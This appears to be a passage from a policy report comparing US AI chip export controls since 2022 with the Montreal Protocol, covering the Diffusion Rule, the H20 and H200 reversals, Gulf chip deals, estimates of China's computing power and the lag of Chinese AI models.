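
### Why partners objected

The second tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27. In a joint statement, European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

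The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) summarises a more practical objection from members of the Parliament, who said the tiers would divide the EU's single market. Goods normally move freely between member countries, but a German company using the exemption for allies had to promise not to send its chips outside the first tier, even to a subsidiary in Poland, without American permission.

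The caps also implied a lasting difference in what countries could do. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes the rule, under which buyers in capped countries could develop any AI models "short of the frontier". The Multilateral Fund set no such limit. It helped a Chinese factory make CFC-free refrigerators like those made in a German factory.

American companies, led by Nvidia and Oracle, warned that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. According to Winter-Levy, some of this opposition was self-serving, and the Biden administration replied that China could not export many advanced chips while its own companies were short of them. That reply still looks sound almost two years later, because Huawei cannot meet demand for its chips. But the United States will have less bargaining power with second-tier countries if Huawei can eventually supply them too.

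### The Gulf deals and the export programme

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule and instead negotiated with individual governments. The Biden administration had already negotiated with the company G42, which sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft to get Nvidia chips. Winter-Levy notes that those talks took months and frustrated most of the people involved.

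The later Gulf deals were much larger. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. Over three years that would be 30 times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the Emirates. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to align their security rules more closely with American ones.

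Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Gulf states still need licences. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the group that contains Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

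These deals favour countries that have something Washington wants. The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy and a lot of money to invest. Kenya could accept the same security conditions but could not finance an equally large data centre in Texas.

The United States also wants to sell complete AI systems. The White House's *AI Action Plan* lists an executive order of 23 July 2025, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government can support approved packages with loans, loan guarantees and insurance.

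The export programme is the nearest thing in current American policy to the Multilateral Fund. The fund gives grants to factories that are phasing out chemicals the protocol controls, while the export programme helps customers pay American companies, and borrowers still have to repay their loans. A country might welcome a loan anyway, especially if it could not otherwise afford a data centre.

### The five countries added in November 2026

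The November 2026 rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States from this requirement. The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting colleagues, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The security argument for the exemption is that American officials can question and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. If Amazon and a Malaysian company order the same servers for use in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier has to wait for a licence. A Japanese or German company in Johor would face the same delay, even though its government is a close American ally.

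Several of the five governments had already been helping. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. That December, Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led statement on secure technology supply chains. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, the data-centre company suspected of diverting chips, as part of an inquiry the FBI requested. They found unused server racks with their graphics processors missing.

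From Washington's point of view, the empty racks are a reason to require licences in Indonesia. But if officials restrict a country because of evidence found in its own raid, other governments have less reason to investigate. The ozone treaty's members dealt with this problem by often offering a plan and money to countries that admitted missing a target.

The American rule relies more on penalties. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system. The timing suggests that domestic politics also mattered. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

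The first official reactions were restrained. Ang quotes Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, as saying the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would examine data centres more closely. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. None of the three threatened to stop cooperating, perhaps because they still need American officials to approve their licences.

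### Tiers based on need and tiers based on trust

A government could work out its status under Article 5 by dividing its consumption by its population. It also knew when its extra time would end, and that its limits would then match other countries'.

American officials decide how far to trust each country, and the licence requirements have no set end date. Their decisions can also change with the administration. Singapore and Poland were both in the second tier in January 2025, but Singapore is now on the list of five and Poland is not.

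Trust is a reasonable test when a policy aims to deny access. A poor country with weak customs checks might need chips badly and still be a good route for smugglers, so giving it easier access because of its poverty would defeat the purpose. But officials could apply the test more predictably, for example by promising to lift the requirement after two years in which random inspections found fewer than 1% of a country's chips missing. Malaysia would then know what it could gain by hiring more inspectors.

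### What compensation could mean for chips

Cooperation can be expensive for a country that rents computing power to Chinese companies. ByteDance's reported plan to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would bring in about $950 million a year in rent, at $3 an hour per chip. That is nearly three times the Multilateral Fund's annual budget. The actual loss would be smaller, because other customers would probably rent many of the chips. A fund like the Multilateral Fund could cover that temporary loss and pay for extra inspectors, without estimating AI's total value to Malaysia.

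Guaranteed cloud access could compensate countries with few chips of their own. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build their AI skills and computing capacity. At $2 an hour per H100, $3 billion would rent about 171,000 of them for a year. The proposed fund is similar in size to the Multilateral Fund, but countries would not have to accept limits in return.

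Cloud access would also leave recipients dependent on the provider. After the interruption of H20 sales to China, a government whose hospitals' software relied on American data centres would worry about losing access too. A guarantee of access would be more credible if the United States could not withdraw it alone. One way to ensure this is a voting rule like the fund's, which requires a majority of donors and a majority of recipients.

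Compensation might cost more over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how more actors seek an AI capability as it becomes cheaper to reproduce, which widens the gap between demand for it and the access that a control regime will tolerate. A fund that paid countries to stay within limits might therefore have to persuade more of them each year, whereas the Multilateral Fund's task for any one chemical shrank as factories converted.

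Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that member countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The United States and its allies would lead the project, though O'Keefe would ideally have China join. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is also open to China in principle, and its main reward for joining is access to the chips.

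China would be the hardest country to compensate. The ozone fund could compensate it with money and new equipment because neither would damage the ozone layer. If the United States guaranteed China computing power in place of the chips it withholds, it would return much of the capability the controls are meant to deny. Money would avoid that problem, but China's AI companies are short of chips, not money. Congress would also be unlikely to approve payments to a military rival, and so far the US government has instead taken a share of the proceeds from chip sales to China.

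A smaller bargain might be possible. The United States could, for example, offer China monitored access to computing power for medical research in return for inspections of China's largest data centres. American officials would learn more about Chinese AI than they do now, and could end the access if the inspections stopped. But China would have to open its most valuable sites to a rival, and it would probably want inspectors in American data centres as well.

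## Do the rules tighten over time, or do they swing?

The Montreal Protocol's members changed its limits by a set procedure, nearly always to tighten them. A company deciding in 1990 whether to build a CFC-free factory could therefore predict fairly easily how strict the rules would be in five years. Buyers and sellers of AI chips have had more trouble predicting the rules. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, in July it said it would allow them again, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

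### How the treaty's members change a limit

The Protocol distinguishes amendments from adjustments. Members need an amendment to add something new, such as another group of chemicals, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and it binds everyone:

1. Expert panels report on the ozone layer and the available substitutes at least every four years.
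2. A government proposes a new limit, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The UN notifies every government of the decision. Six months later it binds them all, including any that voted against it.

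DeSombre finds it astonishing that so little has been written about this procedure, which differs from the two usual ways of making international environmental law. In those, either a commission makes rules that countries can opt out of, or a change has no effect on a country until that country ratifies it.

The requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries dates from 1990. According to the text UNEP publishes, the London Amendment removed an earlier requirement that the two-thirds majority also account for at least half of the members' total consumption, which had let a few heavy users of CFCs block any change. The new rule protects both groups, since developing countries now make up about three-quarters of the membership and could otherwise outvote the rich ones on their own.

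Members have in practice made adjustments by consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. It could still leave the treaty with a year's notice, though it would then face the ban on trade with non-members.

DeSombre's figures show the value of skipping ratification. By September 1999, nearly seven years after the Copenhagen meeting, only 99 of the Protocol's 170 members had ratified the amendment adopted there, which added HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide. The faster CFC and halon deadlines from the same meeting already bound all 170. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, those deadlines became binding on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

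### From a freeze to a full stop

The table gives the limits for developed countries, as cuts from their 1986 levels.

| Meeting | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, end in 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, end in 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, end in 1996 | End in 1994 |

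Small exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, continued after the end dates.

Even the mild terms of 1987 favored tightening. The 50% cut would automatically replace a weaker limit unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it. The London text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints in a treaty collection, also committed the members to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it.

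In February 1992, just before that review, NASA announced that its aircraft had measured record levels of chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms as chlorine destroys ozone, over parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out that week, and President George H. W. Bush soon brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Warmer weather prevented a northern ozone hole that spring, but governments were already preparing to move faster. In November, the Copenhagen meeting adopted the same deadline for all developed countries.

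The Montreal Protocol's members also tightened the rules on later chemicals. In 2007 they moved developing countries' deadline for ending nearly all use of HCFCs from 2040 to 2030.

The ozone rules did loosen once. The treaty cut developed countries' methyl bromide to 30% of the 1991 level in 2003 and was due to end it in 2005, apart from "critical" uses. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no good alternative, and for 2005 the members let the United States use about 37% of its 1991 amount. So lobbying could weaken the ozone rules too. But the United States needed other countries' consent for each year's exemption, and the exemptions shrank to almost nothing over the next decade.

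### Four years of American chip rules

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Main pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Chinese military and surveillance uses | President Biden's national security staff |
| October 2023 | Wider limits that caught the A800 and H800 | Uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training | House Republicans, Commerce Department |
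| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Slowing China's production of advanced chips | National security staff, after long talks with allies |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule for licensing chips worldwide | Keeping powerful AI in secure hands | National security staff, in Biden's last week |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer | Members of Congress from both parties |
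| May 2025 | Suspension of the Diffusion Rule | Burden on companies, harm to relations with partners | Nvidia, Oracle, foreign governments |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology | Nvidia, White House adviser David Sacks, China's curbs on magnets |
| August 2025 | 15% share of H20 revenue for the government | A return for permission to sell | President Trump |
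| December 2025 | Approval in principle for the H200, with a 25% share | American jobs and technological leadership | Nvidia |
| January 2026 | Rule on H200-class chips | Security benefits of American AI leadership | White House, carrying out December's decision |
| May 2026 | Guidance on buyers with Chinese parent companies | Confirming which requirements applied | Confusion since the Diffusion Rule's suspension |
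| November 2026 | Remote-access rule, formal repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule | Stopping buyers from evading controls by renting | Congress, after reports of smuggling and a scandal at Nvidia |

The decisions up to January 2025 followed one line of reasoning. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A year later the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said officials expected to update the controls at least annually. This was the closest American policy came to the treaty's regular reviews, but it was only a statement of intent and had no force after she left office.

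The first large reversal was of the Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Biden's officials issued it days before they left office, so enforcing it fell to successors who did not like it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners in the months before.

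The rule then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Parts of it had confirmed older guidance, so sellers could not be sure whether that guidance still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception that helps manufacturers ship chips between production steps.

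### The H20 ban and its reversal

Republicans and Democrats called for a ban on the H20 in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success drew attention to the Nvidia chips China could still buy. On 9 April officials told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments.

Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to the trade talks over magnets. Sacks argued that a ban would leave the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to grow.

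The chip had not changed since April. Both then and later, it could be used in a supercomputer and could keep Chinese programmers loyal to Nvidia. Officials had changed how they weighed these two considerations, and they published no analysis explaining why.

In August Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its H20 revenue from China and settled for 15%. AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308. Lawyers doubted the arrangement was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia said the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

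### What the H200 rule requires

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says this followed months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

This time the government found a firmer legal basis for its share, which it collects as a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, where they incur the tariff, before sending them to China. If it shipped them directly from Taiwan, officials would still apply a presumption of denial. The detour also lets an American laboratory test each shipment.

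The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several other conditions. An applicant has to certify that Chinese orders will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, including newer models. A Chinese buyer that rents out the chips has to promise not to share the parameters of models trained on them with customers it has not disclosed.

The 50% cap on sales is looser than it looks because it limits Chinese sales to half of everything American customers have bought since the chip first went on sale, rather than half of a single year's purchases. If Americans had bought 1.5 million H200s by the time of an application, Nvidia could send China up to 750,000, even if American customers had by then switched entirely to newer chips.

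### How many chips reached China

The two reversals gave Nvidia permission to sell far more chips than it delivered. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, most of which came before the ban, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 380,000 chips at about $12,000 each. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, after US officials had begun to issue licences, it sold about $50 million worth, or roughly 4,000 chips. By then the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy them. Neither Nvidia nor the US government has said how many H20s the licences covered.

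H200 sales began slowly too. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). If all ten buyers had the same allowance, the licences would cover about a million chips.

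Nvidia's accounts, the best guide to actual sales, show that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, which fits reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the shipments had stopped, but did not explain why.

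AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia has reported in licensed sales. Some may have arrived after the quarter ended or may not yet count as revenue, or the figure could be wrong. If it is right, American policy no longer keeps these chips out of Chinese data centres, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Together, the chips would have about a third more computing power, by TPP, than all the Ascend 910C processors Huawei planned to make in 2026, and Beijing could let them in whenever it chose.

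### Why one set of rules moved steadily

Whether the rules tighten or swing depends partly on who can undo a decision. A government that wants to weaken one of the Protocol's limits needs the same two-thirds vote as one that wants to strengthen it, so an election in one country changes little. American officials can change chip controls without a vote. The 2018 export control law let BIS issue the January 2026 rule without advance notice or public comment, and the rule took effect the day it appeared. The H20 ban lasted three months and the Diffusion Rule four.

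The treaty's slow procedure would work poorly for denying chips to China, though. An adjustment takes at least a year to go from proposal to legal force. CFC users could use that year to replace equipment, but a Chinese AI company would use it to stockpile chips. BIS therefore has a good reason to tighten its rules without notice. It has no similar reason to loosen them quickly, since a buyer can do no harm by knowing in advance that sales will resume.

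The regimes also differ in how people justify changes to the rules. Companies influenced the ozone rules partly through expert panels, whose reports were public. BIS consults industry committees, but no independent panel regularly publishes an assessment of how much the controls slow Chinese AI or how much chip sales slow Huawei. Officials can therefore cite national security to justify a ban in April and sales in July, and outsiders have little evidence to check either claim against. Trade talks can also affect the chip rules, since China can offer magnets in return for a chip licence.

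Under the Montreal Protocol, a chemical firm that had built a plant to make substitutes would have lost money if governments had allowed CFCs back, so each cut gave more companies a reason to support the next. Nvidia, by contrast, gains from a reversal because it can sell the stock that a ban left unsold. Senator Jim Banks says it spent $5 million fighting the Gain AI Act. That is less than a fifth of its average daily licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, so lobbying would be worthwhile even if it rarely worked.

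Some American companies gain from the controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has publicly supported the controls. But the companies that invest most because of the rules are Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, which are Chinese and have no say in US policy.

### Is the long-term trend still towards tightening?

Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend since October 2022 of BIS expanding its controls, "albeit in fits and starts". A good deal of evidence supports this. The first rule covered only chips and tools, and the controls now extend to rented computing power. Apart from a brief ban on chip-design software in 2025, BIS has kept nearly all of the restrictions that limit China's ability to make its own chips.

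The pattern is different for the chips themselves. This table shows the fastest data-centre chip Nvidia could sell in China in each period, compared with a leading chip on the American market.

| Period | Best Nvidia chip for China | TPP | Share of a leading American chip's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring to October 2023 | H800 | 15,832 | 100% of an H100 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | 15% of an H100 |
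| April to July 2025 | Nothing comparable | – | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 | 7% of a B200 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 | 44% of a B200 |

By this measure, American policy in December 2026 is looser than it was in 2024. Morrison Foerster is right about the range of things the rules cover, but the swings have mostly concerned finished chips. That makes sense, because Nvidia can turn a licence for finished chips into revenue within a quarter, and trade negotiators can offer one as an immediate concession. The remote-access rule is, on paper, a large step back towards tightening, but its origins are as political as those of the earlier reversals. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had just resigned. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to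 Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that likewise links it to scrutiny after an alleged espionage case involving Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. An agency rarely says that about its own regulation, and a rule shaped so much by one month's politics could be vulnerable when they change.

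### Bills that would fix the rules in law

Congress has been trying to take some of this discretion away. In September 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to pressure Trump while he was meeting Xi, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. Republicans have gone further, with Senator Banks adding the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

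Faisal describes three main provisions of the act. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, so a future administration could not drop that policy just by withdrawing the November rule. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, including the H200.

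Attaching the chip measures to the defence bill is a promising way to pass them because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott first signalled support for the measures when he endorsed them on 3 December. Faisal says his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act are meant to be attached to the defence bill, while the Remote Access Security Act is a separate bill. None of the four bills was law in early December.

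Nvidia has already begun to adapt. On 30 November it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which had been optional.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent some swings but not all. If it became law at the end of 2026, its ban could expire in mid-2028, when the B200 will be more than three years old. The review of licences may also be weaker than it sounds. Congress can review large arms sales for a similar period, but it has never blocked one this way, because the president can veto the resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. If the chip bill uses the same method, a president determined to approve a sale would usually succeed, though publicly and after a delay.

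American ozone law offers a stronger design. When Congress wrote the CFC phase-out into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the schedule if new science or technology justified it, and let anyone petition the agency to do so. It gave the agency no general power to slow the schedule. A chip law modeled on this one would let BIS tighten its limits immediately but require a vote of Congress to loosen them. Lawmakers would then have to revisit the limits regularly as ordinary chips improved.

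## Have the chip controls achieved their own aim?

Whether Congress should write the chip controls into law depends partly on whether they have worked. American officials have never set a numerical standard for judging the controls, and since 2022 have described their purpose in at least four different ways.

### Four aims

When the first controls came out in October 2022, Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said he wanted to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's armed forces and security services. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had set a much wider aim when he called for "as large of a lead as possible."

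A year later Gina Raimondo spoke of chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", so the target now included China's ability to train leading models. In December 2024 she told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and her department tightened the controls the same month.

The Trump administration added the aim of keeping China dependent on American technology, which requires selling it some chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a continuing argument between two camps. One wants to use America's lead in computing power before it shrinks. The other, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, thinks tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent.

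These aims can conflict. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation. Selling H200s to China therefore helps it train leading models, which Raimondo wanted to prevent, but also keeps Chinese customers on American technology.

China still depends on Nvidia, as the policy of dependence intended, but mostly through channels that Washington is trying to close. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, while only about 40,000 H200s have reached the mainland under the new licences.

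The military aim is the hardest to judge. Software that finds targets in satellite images needs far fewer chips than a chatbot with millions of users. Ten thousand H100s would be less than half a percent of what China is thought to have, so its armed forces could get enough even if the rest of the country were very short of chips. National chip totals are more useful for judging the American lead and China's ability to train large models.

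### China's share of the world's computing power

Recent estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed breakdown. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then compares China's total with a world total of about 20 million.

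| What the running total includes | H100 equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Plus chips from smaller Chinese companies | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The top row is close to the estimate of just over 5% in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled and rented chips. The third row is close to the 10% in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and Chinese production data. The estimates therefore agree more closely than they first appear to.

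These estimates are still uncertain. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. Company accounts support the figures for legal imports and Chinese chips, but the smuggling and rental figures come from simulations that draw values at random from ranges the author thought plausible. After prosecutors revealed the Super Micro case, the author raised the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

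A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how many chips Chinese companies would need for the work they do. It also came to about 2.8 million, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the second estimate's author admits to a lot of "vibes-based guessing".

Chinese government figures provide another check on the number of chips in the country. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers, which equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a later official speech, which gave the total as 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year. If the speech used the same measure, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the table.

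China's share of the world's AI computing power seems to have fallen since 2022. Epoch AI found that the share owned by Chinese companies declined. More recently, the Institute for Progress estimated that China would have 4.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). If the world total grew 2.6-fold during the year, that would be about 9% of it, compared with 14% a year earlier. The two estimates come from different organisations, so the size of the fall is uncertain. China's supply still grew by more than half.

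Counting chips by peak speed also understates China's ability to run finished models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which have fast memory but count as only 224,000 H100s in the table. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model that set a new high on the index in that time was American. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

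Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7% in the 2026 report, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, depending on the test.

A small gap in test scores can hide a long gap in time. If two models score 96% and 98% on the same test, their scores are close partly because neither can exceed 100%, and the weaker model might still need months of work to catch up on harder tasks. The gap in months is a better measure of a lead, although it compares only models that companies have released.

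The lag may now be growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts it at up to nine months and cites export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. A nine-month lag would still be within the range of the past three years.

Chinese companies report serious chip shortages. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly before returning to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). 정 reports that Z.ai was having trouble with a model due that month. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad.

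A company that is late for other reasons has an incentive to blame US export controls, but customers and investors don't like to hear that a supplier is short of capacity. DeepSeek's founder was already complaining about chips in 2024, before his company was famous.

### Why a large gap in chips can mean a short delay

AI developers that are behind can learn from the leaders. Researchers publish many of their methods, and even a secretive company reveals something when it releases a product. When OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering, other developers knew that the approach was worth pursuing and could skip many of the failed experiments that came before it.

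A developer can also copy a strong model's abilities through distillation, in which it sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the best answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models this way.

Distillation needs little computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. But a developer can distil only from a model that someone else has already built, so the method helps it stay close behind the leading developers but not overtake them.

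Falling costs explain much of the rest. Ball (2025) estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that better algorithms and cheaper computing make any given AI capability about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of another's computing power can match the other's present model in about a year. More generally, the delay in months is 12 × log₁₀(gap), where the gap is the ratio of the larger developer's computing power to the smaller's. The table compares this with Ho and colleagues' slower estimate, in which better algorithms alone halve the necessary computation every eight months.

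| Leader's computing power, as a multiple of the follower's | Delay if costs fall tenfold a year | Delay if they halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 29 months |

Doubling the gap from sixfold to twelvefold adds only about four months at the faster pace, or eight at the slower one. A government can therefore make a rival's chip shortage much worse without delaying its models much. The average delay of seven months is shorter than the figure in either column for a sixfold gap, probably because Chinese developers also copy methods and outputs. The calculation is crude, since it applies a national gap to a single company, and Gundlach's research suggests that developers with few chips gain less from new algorithms.

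### Where the shortage should show up

The same trained model can serve a thousand people or a hundred million, depending on how many chips are available to run it. David Feith, who worked on technology policy in both Trump administrations, argues that more computing power lets developers train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Test scores measure only some of these advantages.

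The shortage already limits how many users Chinese companies can serve. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity after releasing its Kimi K3 model and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies charge less, so the difference in use is probably smaller than the difference in revenue.

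Users are an imperfect measure, though, because Chinese companies give many of their models away, and a chip shortage in China does not limit how many Americans can use those models on servers in the United States. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of the use is hard to track.

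The controls' effect is probably easier to see in experiments. Suppose an American company has 600,000 chips and a Chinese one has 100,000, and each needs 60,000 to serve its customers. The American company has 540,000 left for research and the Chinese one has 40,000, so a sixfold gap in total chips becomes more than a thirteenfold gap in chips for research. Justin Lin, who then led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI put an enormous amount of computing power into research, while his own team used most of its computing power to meet customers' demand.

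The same applies to AI agents, since each one uses computing power while it works. Rhodium Group thinks the dispute over controls depends on what happens if AI systems can build their own successors. A company with more chips could then run more AI researchers, and its lead might grow from months to a gap too large for followers to close. If the effects arrive gradually, followers would keep catching up as they do now.

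### What would China have without the controls?

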